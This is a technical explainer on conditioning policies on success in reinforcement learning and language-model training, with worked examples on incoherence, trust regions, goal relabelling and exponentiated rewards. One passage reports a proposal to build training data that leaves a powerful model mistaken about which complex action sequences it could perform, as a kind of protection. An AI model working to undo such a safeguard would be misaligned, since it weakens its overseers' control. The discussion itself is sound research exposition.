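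√(M Δ / 2)

M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the conditioned policy visits a state to how often the successful trajectories do. (The proof uses this ratio, but the paper's main text gives its inverse.) In the example, the jammed highway has a ratio of 4.8. The calculation excludes the late train because the theorem assumes that success is still possible from every state before the end. With M at 4.8, an excess error of 0.01 nats could shift the success rate by up to 15 percentage points, compared with 7 points if the frequencies matched.

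### When the effect vanishes

When transitions are deterministic, the average of V₀(s') over next states is just V₀(s'), so Q₀(s, a) = V₀(s') and the correction to the transition is 1. Conditioning therefore changes only the action probabilities. Karwowski and Douglas prove that trajectories in the conditioned model then have the same distribution as those from running the conditioned policy in the real environment. The chance part of −log P(success) is zero, and M is 1.

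Had the state of the road been up to the man, for instance, the 83% would have been a sensible plan.

Writing text is deterministic in this sense, because each token a language model chooses is added to the text so far. As Russo points out, a model trained on its successful answers therefore has no mismatch between the states it learns from and the states it will reach. If a fixed test decides whether an answer is correct, a model that reproduced the conditioned policy exactly would succeed every time. Real training only approximates that policy, so the trained model sometimes fails, but not because of chance in the transitions.

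Chance can still affect how the result is judged, as when human raters approve an answer on some days and reject the same answer on others. The conditioned model then correctly predicts which texts the trained model will write but overestimates how many the raters will approve.

Assuming success leaves transition probabilities unchanged whenever all the states that can follow an action offer the same chance of success, because the correction V₀(s')/Q₀(s, a) then equals 1. This can happen even when the transitions are random. For example, if finding a seat on the train makes no difference to when the man arrives, assuming that he catches his flight doesn't change the probability that he finds one.

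## What does it do to beliefs about the agent's own later actions?

If the bus gets stuck, the woman still has to decide whether to run. Assuming success makes it more probable both that she will run and that the road will be clear, but she controls only whether she runs.

A forecast conditioned on success can be too optimistic, because it includes good later decisions that she may never make. Her choice at the office can still be too cautious, because it depends on Q₀, which is calculated as if she will keep to her usual habits, even if she is about to improve on them.

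### The stuck bus

Keep the earlier figures: the road is clear on half of all evenings, the bus works 90% of the time on a clear road and 10% if she stays on it in a jam, and walking works 60% of the time. Now suppose that when the bus gets stuck she runs only 5% of the time, and that running works 70% of the time. Her chance of success in a jam is then

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13

Running contributes 0.035 of this, so if she is in a jam and assumes success, the probability that she runs rises from 5% to 0.035/0.13, or 27%.

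Whether 27% is too high depends on how she behaves once she is in the jam. If she falls back on her habits, she will run 5% of the time, and the forecast is too high. If she conditions on success again and acts on the result, she will run 27% of the time, as forecast.

At the office, her Q₀ for the bus is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.13, or 0.515, which is correct if she keeps her habit of running 5% of the time. If she will run 27% of the time instead, her chance of success in a jam doubles to 0.26 and the bus is worth 0.58. So if she assumes she will follow her habits, her forecast is wrong but she makes the right choice, while if she assumes the conditioned policy, she forecasts her own actions correctly but chooses too cautiously.

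The same calculation can contain both 5% and 27% because she has to work out P(success | bus) before she assumes success. In that average, she weights jams by their true probability but her later actions by their prior probability, which is no longer correct once she changes her policy.

Write Q₊(s, a) for the probability of success after action a when all later actions follow the conditioned policy. Then

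Q₀(s, a) = Σ P(s'|s, a) Σ π₀(a'|s') Q₀(s', a')

Q₊(s, a) = Σ P(s'|s, a) Σ π₊(a'|s') Q₊(s', a')

Both formulas use the true transition probabilities and differ only in the policy used for later actions. A proof by Karwowski and Douglas implies that Q₊ is never below Q₀, because the conditioned policy does at least as well as the prior policy from every state. Any error in Q₀ is therefore an underestimate, which distorts the choice when it is larger for some actions than for others. Here Q₀ undervalues the bus but not walking, which involves no later decision.

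The table shows what happens if she repeatedly adopts the conditioned policy as her new prior policy.

| Round | Runs when stuck | Bus's chance of success | Evenings by bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | 5% | 51.5% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 27% | 58.1% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 72% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 78.4% | 79.9% |

By the second round, the bus is a better choice than walking, but she takes it less often than she did at the start. How often she takes the bus in each round depends on its chance of success in the round before, so her first decision lags behind her improvement at the later decision.

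### The mountain race

Karwowski and Douglas illustrate the excess caution with a race in the mountains. A runner can take a path over a ridge or a slower path through a forest, and each path forks once. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish, where success is certain, and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to a late finish, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. The prior policy chooses at random every time, so

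Q₀(ridge) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Q₀(forest) = 0.75

Conditioning on success gives the ridge a probability of 0.5/1.25, or 40%, and the forest 60%. But the conditioned policy never takes the branch that ends in the chasm, because no successful trajectory includes it. A runner who follows this policy always succeeds from the ridge, yet he takes the ridge less than half the time.

| Choice of path | Choice at the fork | Success rate |
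|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | Prior policy | 62.5% |
| Conditioned policy | Prior policy | 65% |
| Conditioned policy | Conditioned policy | 85% |

Most of the improvement comes from the fork. The forecast given success is 100%, but the last 15 percentage points come from luck, because the conditioned model counts every late finish as a success.

Maximizing Q₀ would make things worse. The runner would always go through the forest and succeed 75% of the time, ten percentage points less than a runner who only conditions. Picking the action with the highest Q₀ is optimal when there is a single decision, but here Q₀ is an outdated estimate, and a maximizing runner relies on it fully.

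If the runner instead weighted the paths by Q₊, which is 1 for the ridge and 0.75 for the forest, he would take the ridge 57% of the time and succeed 89% of the time. Compared with this, his excess caution lowers his success rate by about four percentage points.

Repeating the conditioning corrects it slowly. In the second round, the ridge has a value of 1, so its share is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.45), or 47%, and the success rate rises to 86.8%. The ridge becomes the more likely choice in the third round and passes 99% in the nineteenth. One round perfects the choice at the fork, but the runner needs many more to undo the low starting value it gave the ridge.

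The caution gets worse when success depends on more later decisions. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. If the player chooses at random, an opening diamond wins a quarter of the time and an opening heart wins half the time. The conditioned policy therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always win after doing so.

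Suppose the game is longer, so that an opening diamond wins only if ten more diamonds follow it. Its Q₀ falls to 1/1,024, and the conditioned policy chooses it only about 0.2% of the time, even though that policy would still play all ten later diamonds correctly after opening with one. Raising the opening diamond to an even chance would take ten rounds of conditioning.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

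Douglas and colleagues named this problem *predictor-policy incoherence*. The predictor is a model of recorded behaviour, and the policy comes from conditioning that model on success. The agent chooses its current action as if its later actions will match the predictor, although they will follow the conditioned policy.

The predictor can be perfect. Most random players who open with a diamond do lose, and the mistake is to apply this fact to a player who no longer plays at random. A larger model trained on more of the same records would therefore have the same problem.

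In predictor-policy incoherence, a model treats its own action as evidence about what kind of player is acting. This resembles the stock trader's problem, in which a model treats its own purchase as evidence that the price will rise. Suppose some chess records contain games by a few masters and many beginners, all of whom like the same risky opening. Most people who play it are beginners and lose, so a model conditioned on winning will tend to avoid the opening, even if it could play the rest of the game as well as a master.

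Their 2024 paper measured incoherence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a policy and the same policy conditioned on success, summed over all states. But this number is positive even for Russo's two-armed bandit, which has no later actions to be wrong about, so it measures the ordinary slowness of conditioning as well as incoherence.

Karwowski and Douglas later refined the definition. They take a rule for turning chances of success into action probabilities, such as making the probabilities proportional to the chances. They apply this rule to each action's chance of success when later actions follow the policy, and measure how far the policy is from the result. A policy is coherent if the distance is zero. In the mountain race, under the proportional rule, a coherent runner takes the ridge 57% of the time, and the conditioned policy is 0.059 nats away from this.

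The coherent runner still goes through the forest 43% of the time, so a coherent policy isn't necessarily optimal. Repeated conditioning eventually moves him past that rate towards always taking the ridge, so his distance from this particular coherent policy shrinks for three rounds and then grows. In the theorem that incoherence vanishes in the limit, the comparison rule therefore also approaches maximization.

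Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep the problem, by building training data that leaves a powerful model mistaken about which complex sequences of actions it could carry out. By their analysis, though, further training on the model's own actions would gradually remove this protection.

### Why luck is different

An agent can make a belief about its own later actions true by acting on it. The woman who expects to run 27% of the time when she is stuck can condition again in the jam and do exactly that. Conditioning on taking the bus and succeeding also makes her believe that the road is 87% likely to be clear, but it will still be clear only half the time.

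So an agent should revise its beliefs about its own later actions by assuming success, but not its beliefs about the world. The man going to the airport used that assumption a second time to revise his belief about the traffic, and ended up preferring the highway when the train was better. The runner gets a more accurate value for the ridge when he uses it a second time to revise his own choice at the fork. Q₊ revises only the later actions and keeps the true transition probabilities. To use Q₊, an agent has to work out its later decisions before its earlier ones.

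Karwowski and Douglas show the same difference in another way. They prove that in deterministic environments, the equivalence between k rounds of conditioning and k straight successes with the same action also holds for whole sequences of actions. For two rounds of conditioning in the mountain race, we assume the runner follows one complete route twice and succeeds both times. Half of the ridge routes always succeed, so the ridge gets a weight of 1/2. A forest route succeeds twice with probability (3/4)², so the forest gets a weight of 9/16. The ridge's share is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5625), or 47%, the same as before.

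If the runner chose at random again at the fork on his second attempt, the ridge would succeed both times only a quarter of the time, and its share would fall to 31%. Following the same route instead means repeating the good choice at the fork, which he can do. When transitions are random, the equivalence no longer holds, because assuming the same trajectory twice also assumes that chance events turn out the same way both times.

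Beliefs about later actions that come from conditioning on success are accurate only if the agent will follow the conditioned policy. If a robot uses conditioning for its first step and then returns to its old program, its later actions should keep their prior probabilities. Another person's actions are chance events throughout, so a chess player can't make an opponent blunder by expecting a blunder.

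Moral philosophers debate a related question, whether what an agent would later do affects what she ought to do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard case, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. Professor Procrastinate can agree or decline to review a graduate student's paper. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else gives the student mediocre comments, and the student gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes it, the student gets no offer. Having agreed, she would be able to write the review but would not do it. Actualists say that she should decline because of what she would do, while possibilists say that she should agree because of what she could do. Critics object that possibilism can require an act that leads to the worst outcome,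 and that actualism excuses people from obligations because of their own bad dispositions. Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* proposes weighing an act by the probabilities of the free actions that might follow it. Q₀ has this form, with the probabilities taken from the prior policy. But actualists and possibilists can agree about what Procrastinate will do and still disagree about what she ought to do. An incoherent agent has the simpler problem of choosing on a wrong assumption about what it will do.

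### A test with tic-tac-toe

In 2024, Douglas and colleagues trained a small network of 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, using an encoding similar to the Decision Transformer's. They then conditioned the network on winning, had it play against an opponent that moved at random, and trained it further on 10,000 of its own games. They did this twice and repeated the whole experiment four times. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

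| Network | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, moving first | 0.7125 | 0.8225 | 0.8325 |
| Conditioned, moving second | 0.6150 | 0.6775 | 0.6825 |
| Unconditioned, moving first | 0.5725 | 0.7250 | 0.7675 |

The scores rose as the theory predicts, but they would probably have risen without any incoherence. Repeated conditioning improves even a single decision, where incoherence can't occur. The network improved even more when it wasn't conditioned on winning, as you'd expect, because its new training games came from a stronger player. So better scores alone don't show that the network had begun to account for its own later skill.

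The experiment's measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily either. For the first player it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theory predicts better play after each round but greater coherence only in the limit.

The training data also misrepresented the opponent. In a list with every possible game once, a move that ends the game appears once, while a move that lets the game continue appears once for each possible continuation. If the opponent has four free squares and one of them wins, a random opponent takes the win a quarter of the time, but the win may be only one of 19 continuations in the list. Games against the real opponent would correct this error, so some of the improvement may have come from better beliefs about chance events.

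A cleaner test would use positions where Q₀ and Q₊ favour different moves and check which move the network prefers. Karwowski and Douglas suggest a similar test on Decision Transformers trained on a game such as chess, where a researcher could control the data and compute both answers exactly. Their code covers only toy problems, and they leave the chess test to future work. They also leave open whether incoherence noticeably hurts the performance of trained models.

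### When the caution costs nothing

An inaccurate Q₀ does no harm if it still leads to the best outcome. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) identified a large class of problems where this happens, namely deterministic environments in which each state can be reached in only one way and every trajectory ends in certain success or certain failure. A language model answering a mathematics question fits this description. They proved that an agent in such an environment can find an optimal policy by computing Q₀ for a prior policy that acts completely at random and always taking the action with the highest value.

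A random policy gives every sequence of actions a positive probability, so Q₀ is positive exactly when at least one continuation succeeds. If success is possible, the action with the highest Q₀ therefore keeps it possible, and at the last step an action that can succeed is certain to succeed.

The theorem doesn't cover the mountain race or the card game, because each has a safe option that succeeds only some of the time. Such an option can look better than a certain win that depends on several correct moves. Without such an option, every action with a positive Q₀ has a Q₊ of 1, so an agent that follows the conditioned policy perfectly can take any of these actions. The conditioned policy still favors actions with more successful continuations. This can help a real network, which sometimes makes mistakes and then has more ways to recover.

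He and colleagues built a training method on this result. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the method beat existing ones by 8.2 points when the model had one attempt per problem and by 16.8 points when it had 256. These gains don't directly test the theorem, because the practical method estimates the values through the language model's own parameters and samples actions instead of always taking the best one.

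Many problems the theorem doesn't cover also work this way. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 deterministic environments drawn from Atari games, levels from other video games and small grid worlds. They listed every state and computed the random policy's values exactly, using returns instead of yes-or-no success. In about two-thirds of the environments, always taking the action with the highest of these values was optimal. They then compared this with the results of PPO, a popular learning algorithm that repeatedly tries out its current policy and adjusts it.

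| Is it optimal to act on the random policy's values? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where the random policy's values were a reliable guide and in 29% of the others. Laidlaw and colleagues used this pattern to define the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent has to search to find the best next action if it uses random play to judge everything after those steps.

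Karwowski and Douglas see a link to incoherence but leave the exact relationship to future work. In their terms, learning tends to succeed when the best action is the same whether later actions follow the prior policy or the conditioned one. They suggest that algorithms such as PPO approximate plain conditioning on success. The correlation is strong but doesn't establish this explanation, and PPO keeps learning from its own actions, which should remove incoherence. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a more direct explanation, that PPO explores at random and so learns quickly wherever random play already points to the best action.

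The pattern persists when the environment is somewhat random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports results for versions of these environments with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Acting on the random policy's values was approximately optimal in more than half of them, and looking a few steps ahead was enough in many more. All of these figures come from games and grid worlds, which the original study sometimes shortened to keep the number of states manageable. The figures are weak evidence about tasks that need a long series of precise actions, where Q₀ is likely to be furthest from the truth.

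## Does the conditioned policy still improve matters over several steps?

The conditioned policy's chance of success from any state is never lower than the prior policy's, provided that the agent conditions exactly, keeps the same definition of success throughout, and recomputes its action in each state it actually reaches. Its forecasts may still be too optimistic and its early choices too cautious.

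### The proof

In every state, the conditioned policy is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) Q₀(s, a) / V₀(s)

Suppose the agent follows it for one step and then goes back to the prior policy. Nothing later has changed, so Q₀ is the correct value of each action, and the formula for a single decision applies:

Σ π₊(a | s) Q₀(s, a) = V₀(s) + Var(Q₀) / V₀(s)

As before, the variance can't be negative, so conditioning for one step is at least as good as not conditioning at all.

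If the agent conditions for two steps, the first takes it to some next state s', where one more step of conditioning is worth at least V₀(s'). The agent reaches each s' with its true transition probability, so averaging over the next states preserves the inequality. Two steps of conditioning are therefore at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and so on to the end of the trajectory. Russo uses this standard dynamic programming argument to show that the relative gain from any state s is at least the action-influence there, Var(Q₀)/V₀(s)².

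For the woman whose bus may get stuck, the steps look like this:

| Where she conditions | Bus's chance of success | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| At the office only | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| At the office and on a stuck bus | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Russo also gives the exact gain. It is the sum over all states of Var(Q₀)/V₀(s) multiplied by the number of times the conditioned policy visits the state per trajectory. Conditioning at the office adds 0.2 percentage points. On a stuck bus, conditioning raises her chance by 13 points, and since she gets stuck on 39% of evenings, this adds another 5.1 points.

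### Why the optimistic forecast does no harm

The model behind this improvement also predicts that she will certainly catch the train. This prediction does no harm, because she takes only π₊ from the model and conditions again from whatever state she actually reaches on the road.

The forecast does affect her if she stops watching the road and follows a fixed plan. Suppose that at the office she draws one complete successful evening from the conditioned model and commits to its actions. Among the successful evenings by bus, the road is clear on 87%, and she runs on only 3.4%. If the real bus gets stuck, she will almost always stay in her seat, because her plan usually comes from an evening without a jam. She now runs from a jam less often than she did under her old habit, which was 5% of the time. Her success rate falls from 53.2% to 53.0%. This assumes that she stays on the bus if she planned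 to run but the road is clear.

She makes the same choice at the office either way, so the whole difference between 58.5% and 53.0% comes from whether she conditions again once she is stuck.

The state also has to contain everything that affects what happens next. If her chance of catching the train depends on whether she bought a ticket that morning, "on a stuck bus with ten minutes left" is not a complete state. Russo notes that the state may need to hold the full history when the recorded trajectories come from a mixture of policies, because her earlier actions are then evidence about which policy produced the record, and so about what happens next.

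### The problem that conditioning solves

Russo's main result is that conditioning on success exactly solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods search for a better policy by maximizing an estimate of the gain. The estimate is accurate only near the current policy, so these methods also limit how far the new policy can be from it.

The estimate uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the prior policy's average:

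A₀(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) − V₀(s)

Write d₀(s) for how often the prior policy visits state s per trajectory, and d⁺(s) for how often its successful trajectories do. Write χ²(s) for the chi-squared divergence between a candidate policy π and the prior policy in state s, and I(s) for the action-influence. Among all policies π, the conditioned policy maximizes

Σ d₀(s) Σ π(a | s) A₀(s, a)

subject to

Σ d⁺(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σ d⁺(s) I(s)

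The outer sums run over states and the inner one over actions. The top line estimates the gain, assuming the new policy will visit each state as often as the old one did. The other line limits how far the new policy can move from the old one.

To see why, rearrange the formula for the conditioned policy:

π₊(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1 = A₀(s, a) / V₀(s)

Conditioning changes each action's probability by a percentage equal to its relative advantage. Running from a stuck bus succeeds 70% of the time, against an average of 13%, so its relative advantage is 438% and its probability rises from 5% to 27%. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that changes proportional to the relative advantages, like these, give the largest estimated gain for a fixed total amount of change.

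For a single decision, the relative improvement, the chi-squared change in the policy and the action-influence were all equal. Russo proves that they are also equal in every state, where the improvement is the average relative advantage, Σ π₊(a | s) A₀(s, a) / V₀(s). For the woman, all three are 0.004 at the office and 1.01 on a stuck bus.

Over several steps, the identity gives only an estimate of the overall improvement. Developers add up the change in the policy at each state along a successful trajectory, then average over successful trajectories. The woman passes through the office on every successful evening and through a jam on 9.8% of them, so the estimate is 0.004 + 0.098 × 1.01, a relative gain of 10.3%. The true gain is 10.0%, slightly lower because she now takes the bus less often and has fewer chances to improve on her behaviour in a jam. In the mountain race, where conditioning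 moves the runner further from the path with the fork that matters, the estimate is 44% and the true gain is 36%.

Russo concludes that exact conditioning fails by hardly changing the policy, as in the two-armed bandit, and that comparing the two policies shows this. That is right, but a small change might mean either that the choice of action barely matters or that the prior policy has never tried the action that would make a difference. If the woman had never left a stuck bus, the action-influence there would be zero, even though running works seven times as often as staying.

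He also calls the method conservative, because chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes moving probability to rare actions. If the prior policy takes an action once in a million times, a new policy with a chi-squared limit of 1 could take it about once in a thousand times. A limit of 1 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior policy would allow nearly one in ten. But conditioning has no fixed limit, because the action-influence determines how far the policy moves. If the one-in-a-million action always works and everything else always fails, the action-influence is about a million, and the conditioned policy takes that action every time. The conditioned policy stays close to the prior when the differences between actions are small compared with the average chance of success, but it can move very far from the prior when they are large.

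### Learning the policy from examples

These guarantees hold for the exact conditioned policy, which a trained network only approximates. Russo's bound limits the resulting difference in success rate to √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the network's excess prediction error per trajectory.

The proof starts from the training error on successful trajectories. No state is more than M times as common in the conditioned policy's trajectories as in the successful ones, so the error on the conditioned policy's trajectories is at most MΔ. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, if two distributions have a divergence of D, the probabilities they give any event, including success, differ by at most √(D/2).

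For the man going to the airport, M is 4.8, which comes from the jammed highway. The inverse ratio in Russo's main text gives about 4.17, which comes from the clear highway, and the two values are close only by coincidence. Extra examples of clear roads do little harm, so the bound has to account for the shortage of jams.

The figure of 4.8 leaves out the case where the train is late, in which the man has no chance of success under the prior policy. A developer can count a late train as a failure straight away. Brun and Sun treat such states this way, and point out that the agent then can't improve its behaviour in them.

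The woman's M is about 4. Under the conditioned policy, she gets stuck in a jam on 39% of evenings, but evenings with jams make up only 10% of the successful evenings that a network would learn from. Yet 96% of her improvement comes from what she does in a jam. The theorem guarantees that a learned policy is no worse than her old habits only if the bound is at most her total gain of 5.3 points, which requires Δ to be at most about 0.0014 nats. A network with a larger error might still do better than her habits, but without that guarantee.

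### Text generation and agents that use tools

When a language model writes an answer, M is 1, but Δ still adds up over the whole answer. An excess error of 0.0001 nats per token comes to 0.1 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the bound is then about 22 percentage points.

Many language models also act as agents that run commands, search the web or call other programs. The replies become part of the state, and the model doesn't choose them. A reply can be a chance event for the model even if the computer that produces it follows fixed rules. For example, a command to open a file always fails if the file is missing, but the model can't predict the result with certainty if its input doesn't show whether the file exists.

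Suppose an agent begins every task by calling an online service that answers 80% of the time. It completes 90% of its tasks when the service answers and 20% when it doesn't, so its overall success rate is 76%. Failed calls occur in 20% of all runs but in only 5.3% of the successful ones, so M is at least 3.8. A developer who keeps only successful runs will have few examples of how to recover from a failed call.

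Developers usually train such agents only on the tokens the agent itself produced. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, treats this as an absolute rule and warns that a model also trained to predict the replies will learn to invent web pages and search results instead of looking them up. Conditioning on success gives another reason to be cautious about training on the replies. An agent trained on its own tokens in successful runs learns π₊, but if it is also trained on the replies in those runs, it learns the altered transition probabilities, under which the service answers 95% of the time.

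But predicting replies can also be useful. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained two models on recorded terminal sessions. One version of each model learned to predict only the agent's tokens, and the other learned to predict the terminal's output too. Both versions then had the same reinforcement learning. On 89 command-line tasks, the smaller model solved 7.2% at the first attempt if it had learned to predict the output and 5.6% if it hadn't. The larger model solved fewer tasks at the first attempt if it had learned to predict the output (11.0% against 12.3%), but more within 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). *ECHO* (2026) adds the same kind of prediction during reinforcement learning, and its models became much better at predicting terminal output.

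Neither work tests whether agents become optimistic about luck. By Bayes' rule, this optimism would come from keeping only the successful runs. An agent that learned to predict replies from all its runs, including the failures, would learn that the service answers 80% of the time.

### Repeating the conditioning

Brun and Sun use this improvement to prove that repeated conditioning converges to the best performance the original actions allow. No round lowers the success rate, so it must approach some limit. If one of the original actions stayed better than the policy's average, its probability would keep multiplying until the policy almost always chose it, so the success rate can stop improving only when no original action beats the average.

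The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a positive chance of success from every state at the start. It also requires every policy to have a finite, well-defined value, which rules out problems where an agent can collect rewards forever by looping. It allows chance events.

With several steps, it is much less clear how fast the rounds converge. For problems with *discounting*, where a reward counts for less the later it arrives, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value grows no faster than (1/ε)ᵖ. The exponent p depends on the problem and can be very large. Suppose each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less, and the best action in the least promising state is initially worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula then gives a p of about 98, so coming within 0.1 of the best value could take more than 10⁹⁸ rounds.

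This is a worst-case limit, and Brun and Sun say that convergence may be faster on typical problems. The runner in the mountain race takes the ridge 99% of the time by the nineteenth round. But neither his race nor conditioning on success in general involves discounting, so the proof of convergence applies but the rate doesn't. Brun and Sun also discuss an earlier analysis of reward-weighted regression, which makes the same update. The analysis shows that in discounted problems the remaining error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but not how many rounds pass before this begins.

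All of these results assume that the agent computes each round exactly. With a limited number of trajectories, it can lose a good action by chance. Suppose the prior policy takes an action 1% of the time and the action succeeds half the time. There is a 37% chance that 200 trajectories contain no successful example of it. A policy that copied the successful trajectories exactly would then give that action zero probability, and later rounds of conditioning could not restore it.

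### Pooling data from many goals

The guarantee also requires a single, fixed success event. Developers often train one agent to reach many goals, such as moving a robot's arm to any position a user names. When an attempt misses its goal, they relabel it as a success for the position it did reach. For each goal, the agent then learns to imitate the attempts that ended there, even if it was pursuing a different goal. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* and some versions of *upside-down reinforcement learning* work this way.

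*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this amounts to two operations. Pooling the data averages the agent's policies for different goals into one, and conditioning on a goal then improves on that average. The agent can still end up worse than before, because the average may be much worse for a given goal than the agent's previous policy for it.

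*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest example, which amounts to two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp 60% of the time and the other lamp 40% of the time. Each lamp is the agent's goal half the time. The best policy is always to press the goal lamp's own button, which succeeds 60% of the time.

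Suppose the agent already does this. In the pooled data, it presses each button half the time, and whichever lamp lights up, the agent pressed the matching button in 60% of those attempts. After training, it therefore presses the matching button only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Further rounds leave it at 52%, because the pooled data again contain each button equally often. More data or a larger network wouldn't help. If the agent instead collected data for only one lamp, starting from random presses, each round would multiply the odds of pressing the matching button by 1.5. After 12 rounds, the agent would press that button more than 99% of the time.

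Eysenbach and colleagues give a similar example with two equally likely tasks and a continuous range of actions, in which one round lowers the average return by about 13%. They also prove that, for some problems, the agent's performance on a task gets worse in every round.

Their remedy is to undo the averaging. The agent learns both the usual policy for each goal and the average policy over all goals, and divides the first by the second. This ratio measures how much each action helps with the goal, and the agent uses it to adjust its previous policy for that goal. With the lamps, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 for the matching button and 0.4/0.5 for the other, so an agent that always pressed the matching button continues to do so. With several steps, the convergence proof also requires discarding relabelled attempts if the policy that produced them differs too much from the policy for the new goal.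 In their experiments, the method worked without discarding any.

On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the remedy's median improvement was only 3%. It was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the data towards poor actions, and 62% when they skewed the choice of goals. They suggest that the usual tests may be easy for the pooled method because the data in those tests are close to uniform.

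Pooling does little damage when chance plays a small part. If each button lights its own lamp 99% of the time, the pooled method succeeds 98.02% of the time, compared with 99% for the best policy. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated pooling converges to an optimal policy when transitions are deterministic and, under some further conditions, to a nearly optimal one when they are nearly deterministic. The paper also gives an example, further from the deterministic case, in which an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities causes a jump in the agent's success rate.

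## What changes when a high return stands in for success?

Conditioning never lowers the probability of the event that the agent conditions on. If the woman only wants to catch her train, that guarantee is all she needs. But many aims, such as making money or scoring points, are a matter of degree. To condition on a high return, someone has to choose a yes-or-no event to stand in for it, and the guarantee then covers only that event. If the event is chosen badly, conditioning can make it more likely while lowering the average return, even with only one decision.

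### Turning rewards into probabilities

Levine adds an imaginary yes-or-no event, called "optimal", to every step of a trajectory. Its probability depends on the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s:

P(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A probability can't exceed 1, so this requires rewards of zero or less. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from every reward meets this requirement.

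The agent then assumes that every step is optimal. For a given trajectory, the probabilities of these events multiply, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum:

P(every step optimal | trajectory) = exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) × … = exp(return)

When a trajectory is weighted by the exponential of its return, each extra unit of return multiplies its weight by about 2.7. The exponential is also convenient because rewards the agent has already collected multiply the weights of all its remaining options by the same factor. That factor cancels, so the agent can ignore those rewards when choosing what to do next.

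### The parking ticket

A driver can pay £1 for a parking ticket or leave the car without one. An inspector comes half the time, and the fine is £10. Paying gives a reward of −1. Not paying gives 0 or −10 with equal chance, an average of −5, so paying is much the better choice on average. The chances of the optimal event rank the two actions the other way round:

Paying: exp(−1) = 0.368

Not paying: 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10) = 0.500

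Suppose the driver's prior policy is to pay half the time. Conditioning on the optimal event raises the probability of not paying to 0.500/0.868, or 57.6%.

| | Prior policy | Conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does not pay | 50% | 57.6% |
| Probability of the optimal event | 0.434 | 0.444 |
| Average reward | −3.00 | −3.30 |

Conditioning raises the probability of the optimal event by exactly the amount the single-decision gain formula gives, but the driver loses an extra 30p per visit. Each round of conditioning multiplies the odds of not paying by 1.36, so after 15 rounds the driver skips the ticket 99% of the time and loses £4.96 on average. Brun and Sun's convergence theorem still applies, but the performance being maximized is the probability of the optimal event.

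The earlier problems don't explain this result, because the calculation uses the inspector's true probability and there are no later actions to be wrong about. Even for a single decision, then, conditioning is sound only if the event being conditioned on matches the aim.

Here the mismatch comes from the shape of the exponential. A £10 fine already reduces the probability of the optimal event almost to zero, so a larger fine can hardly reduce it further. If the fine were a million pounds, not paying would still score 0.5 and paying 0.368.

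The choice even depends on the unit of money:

| Unit for the rewards | Does not pay | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pence | 100% | £5.00 |
| Pounds | 57.6% | £3.30 |
| Tens of pounds | 43.0% | £2.72 |
| Hundreds of pounds | 49.0% | £2.96 |

Changing the unit divides every reward by a constant, which Levine calls the *temperature*. At a high temperature the rewards are small, and for small numbers the exponential is almost a straight line, so the chances of success rank the actions by their average rewards. But those chances also become nearly equal. With rewards in hundreds of pounds they are 0.990 and 0.952, so conditioning hardly changes the policy, as in Russo's two-armed bandit.

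### Why variance earns a bonus

The same preference for gambles affects planning over several steps. Levine works with logarithms:

Q(s, a) = log P(every remaining step optimal | s, a)

V(s) = log P(every remaining step optimal | s)

These are the logarithms of Q₀ and V₀ when success means that every remaining step is optimal. For that to happen, the present step must be optimal, which has probability exp(r(s, a)), and so must every step from the next state s', which has probability exp(V(s')). Averaging over the possible next states gives

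exp(Q(s, a)) = exp(r(s, a)) × E[exp(V(s'))]

and taking logarithms gives what reinforcement learning calls a *backup*, a rule for computing the value of an action from the values of the states that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s'))]

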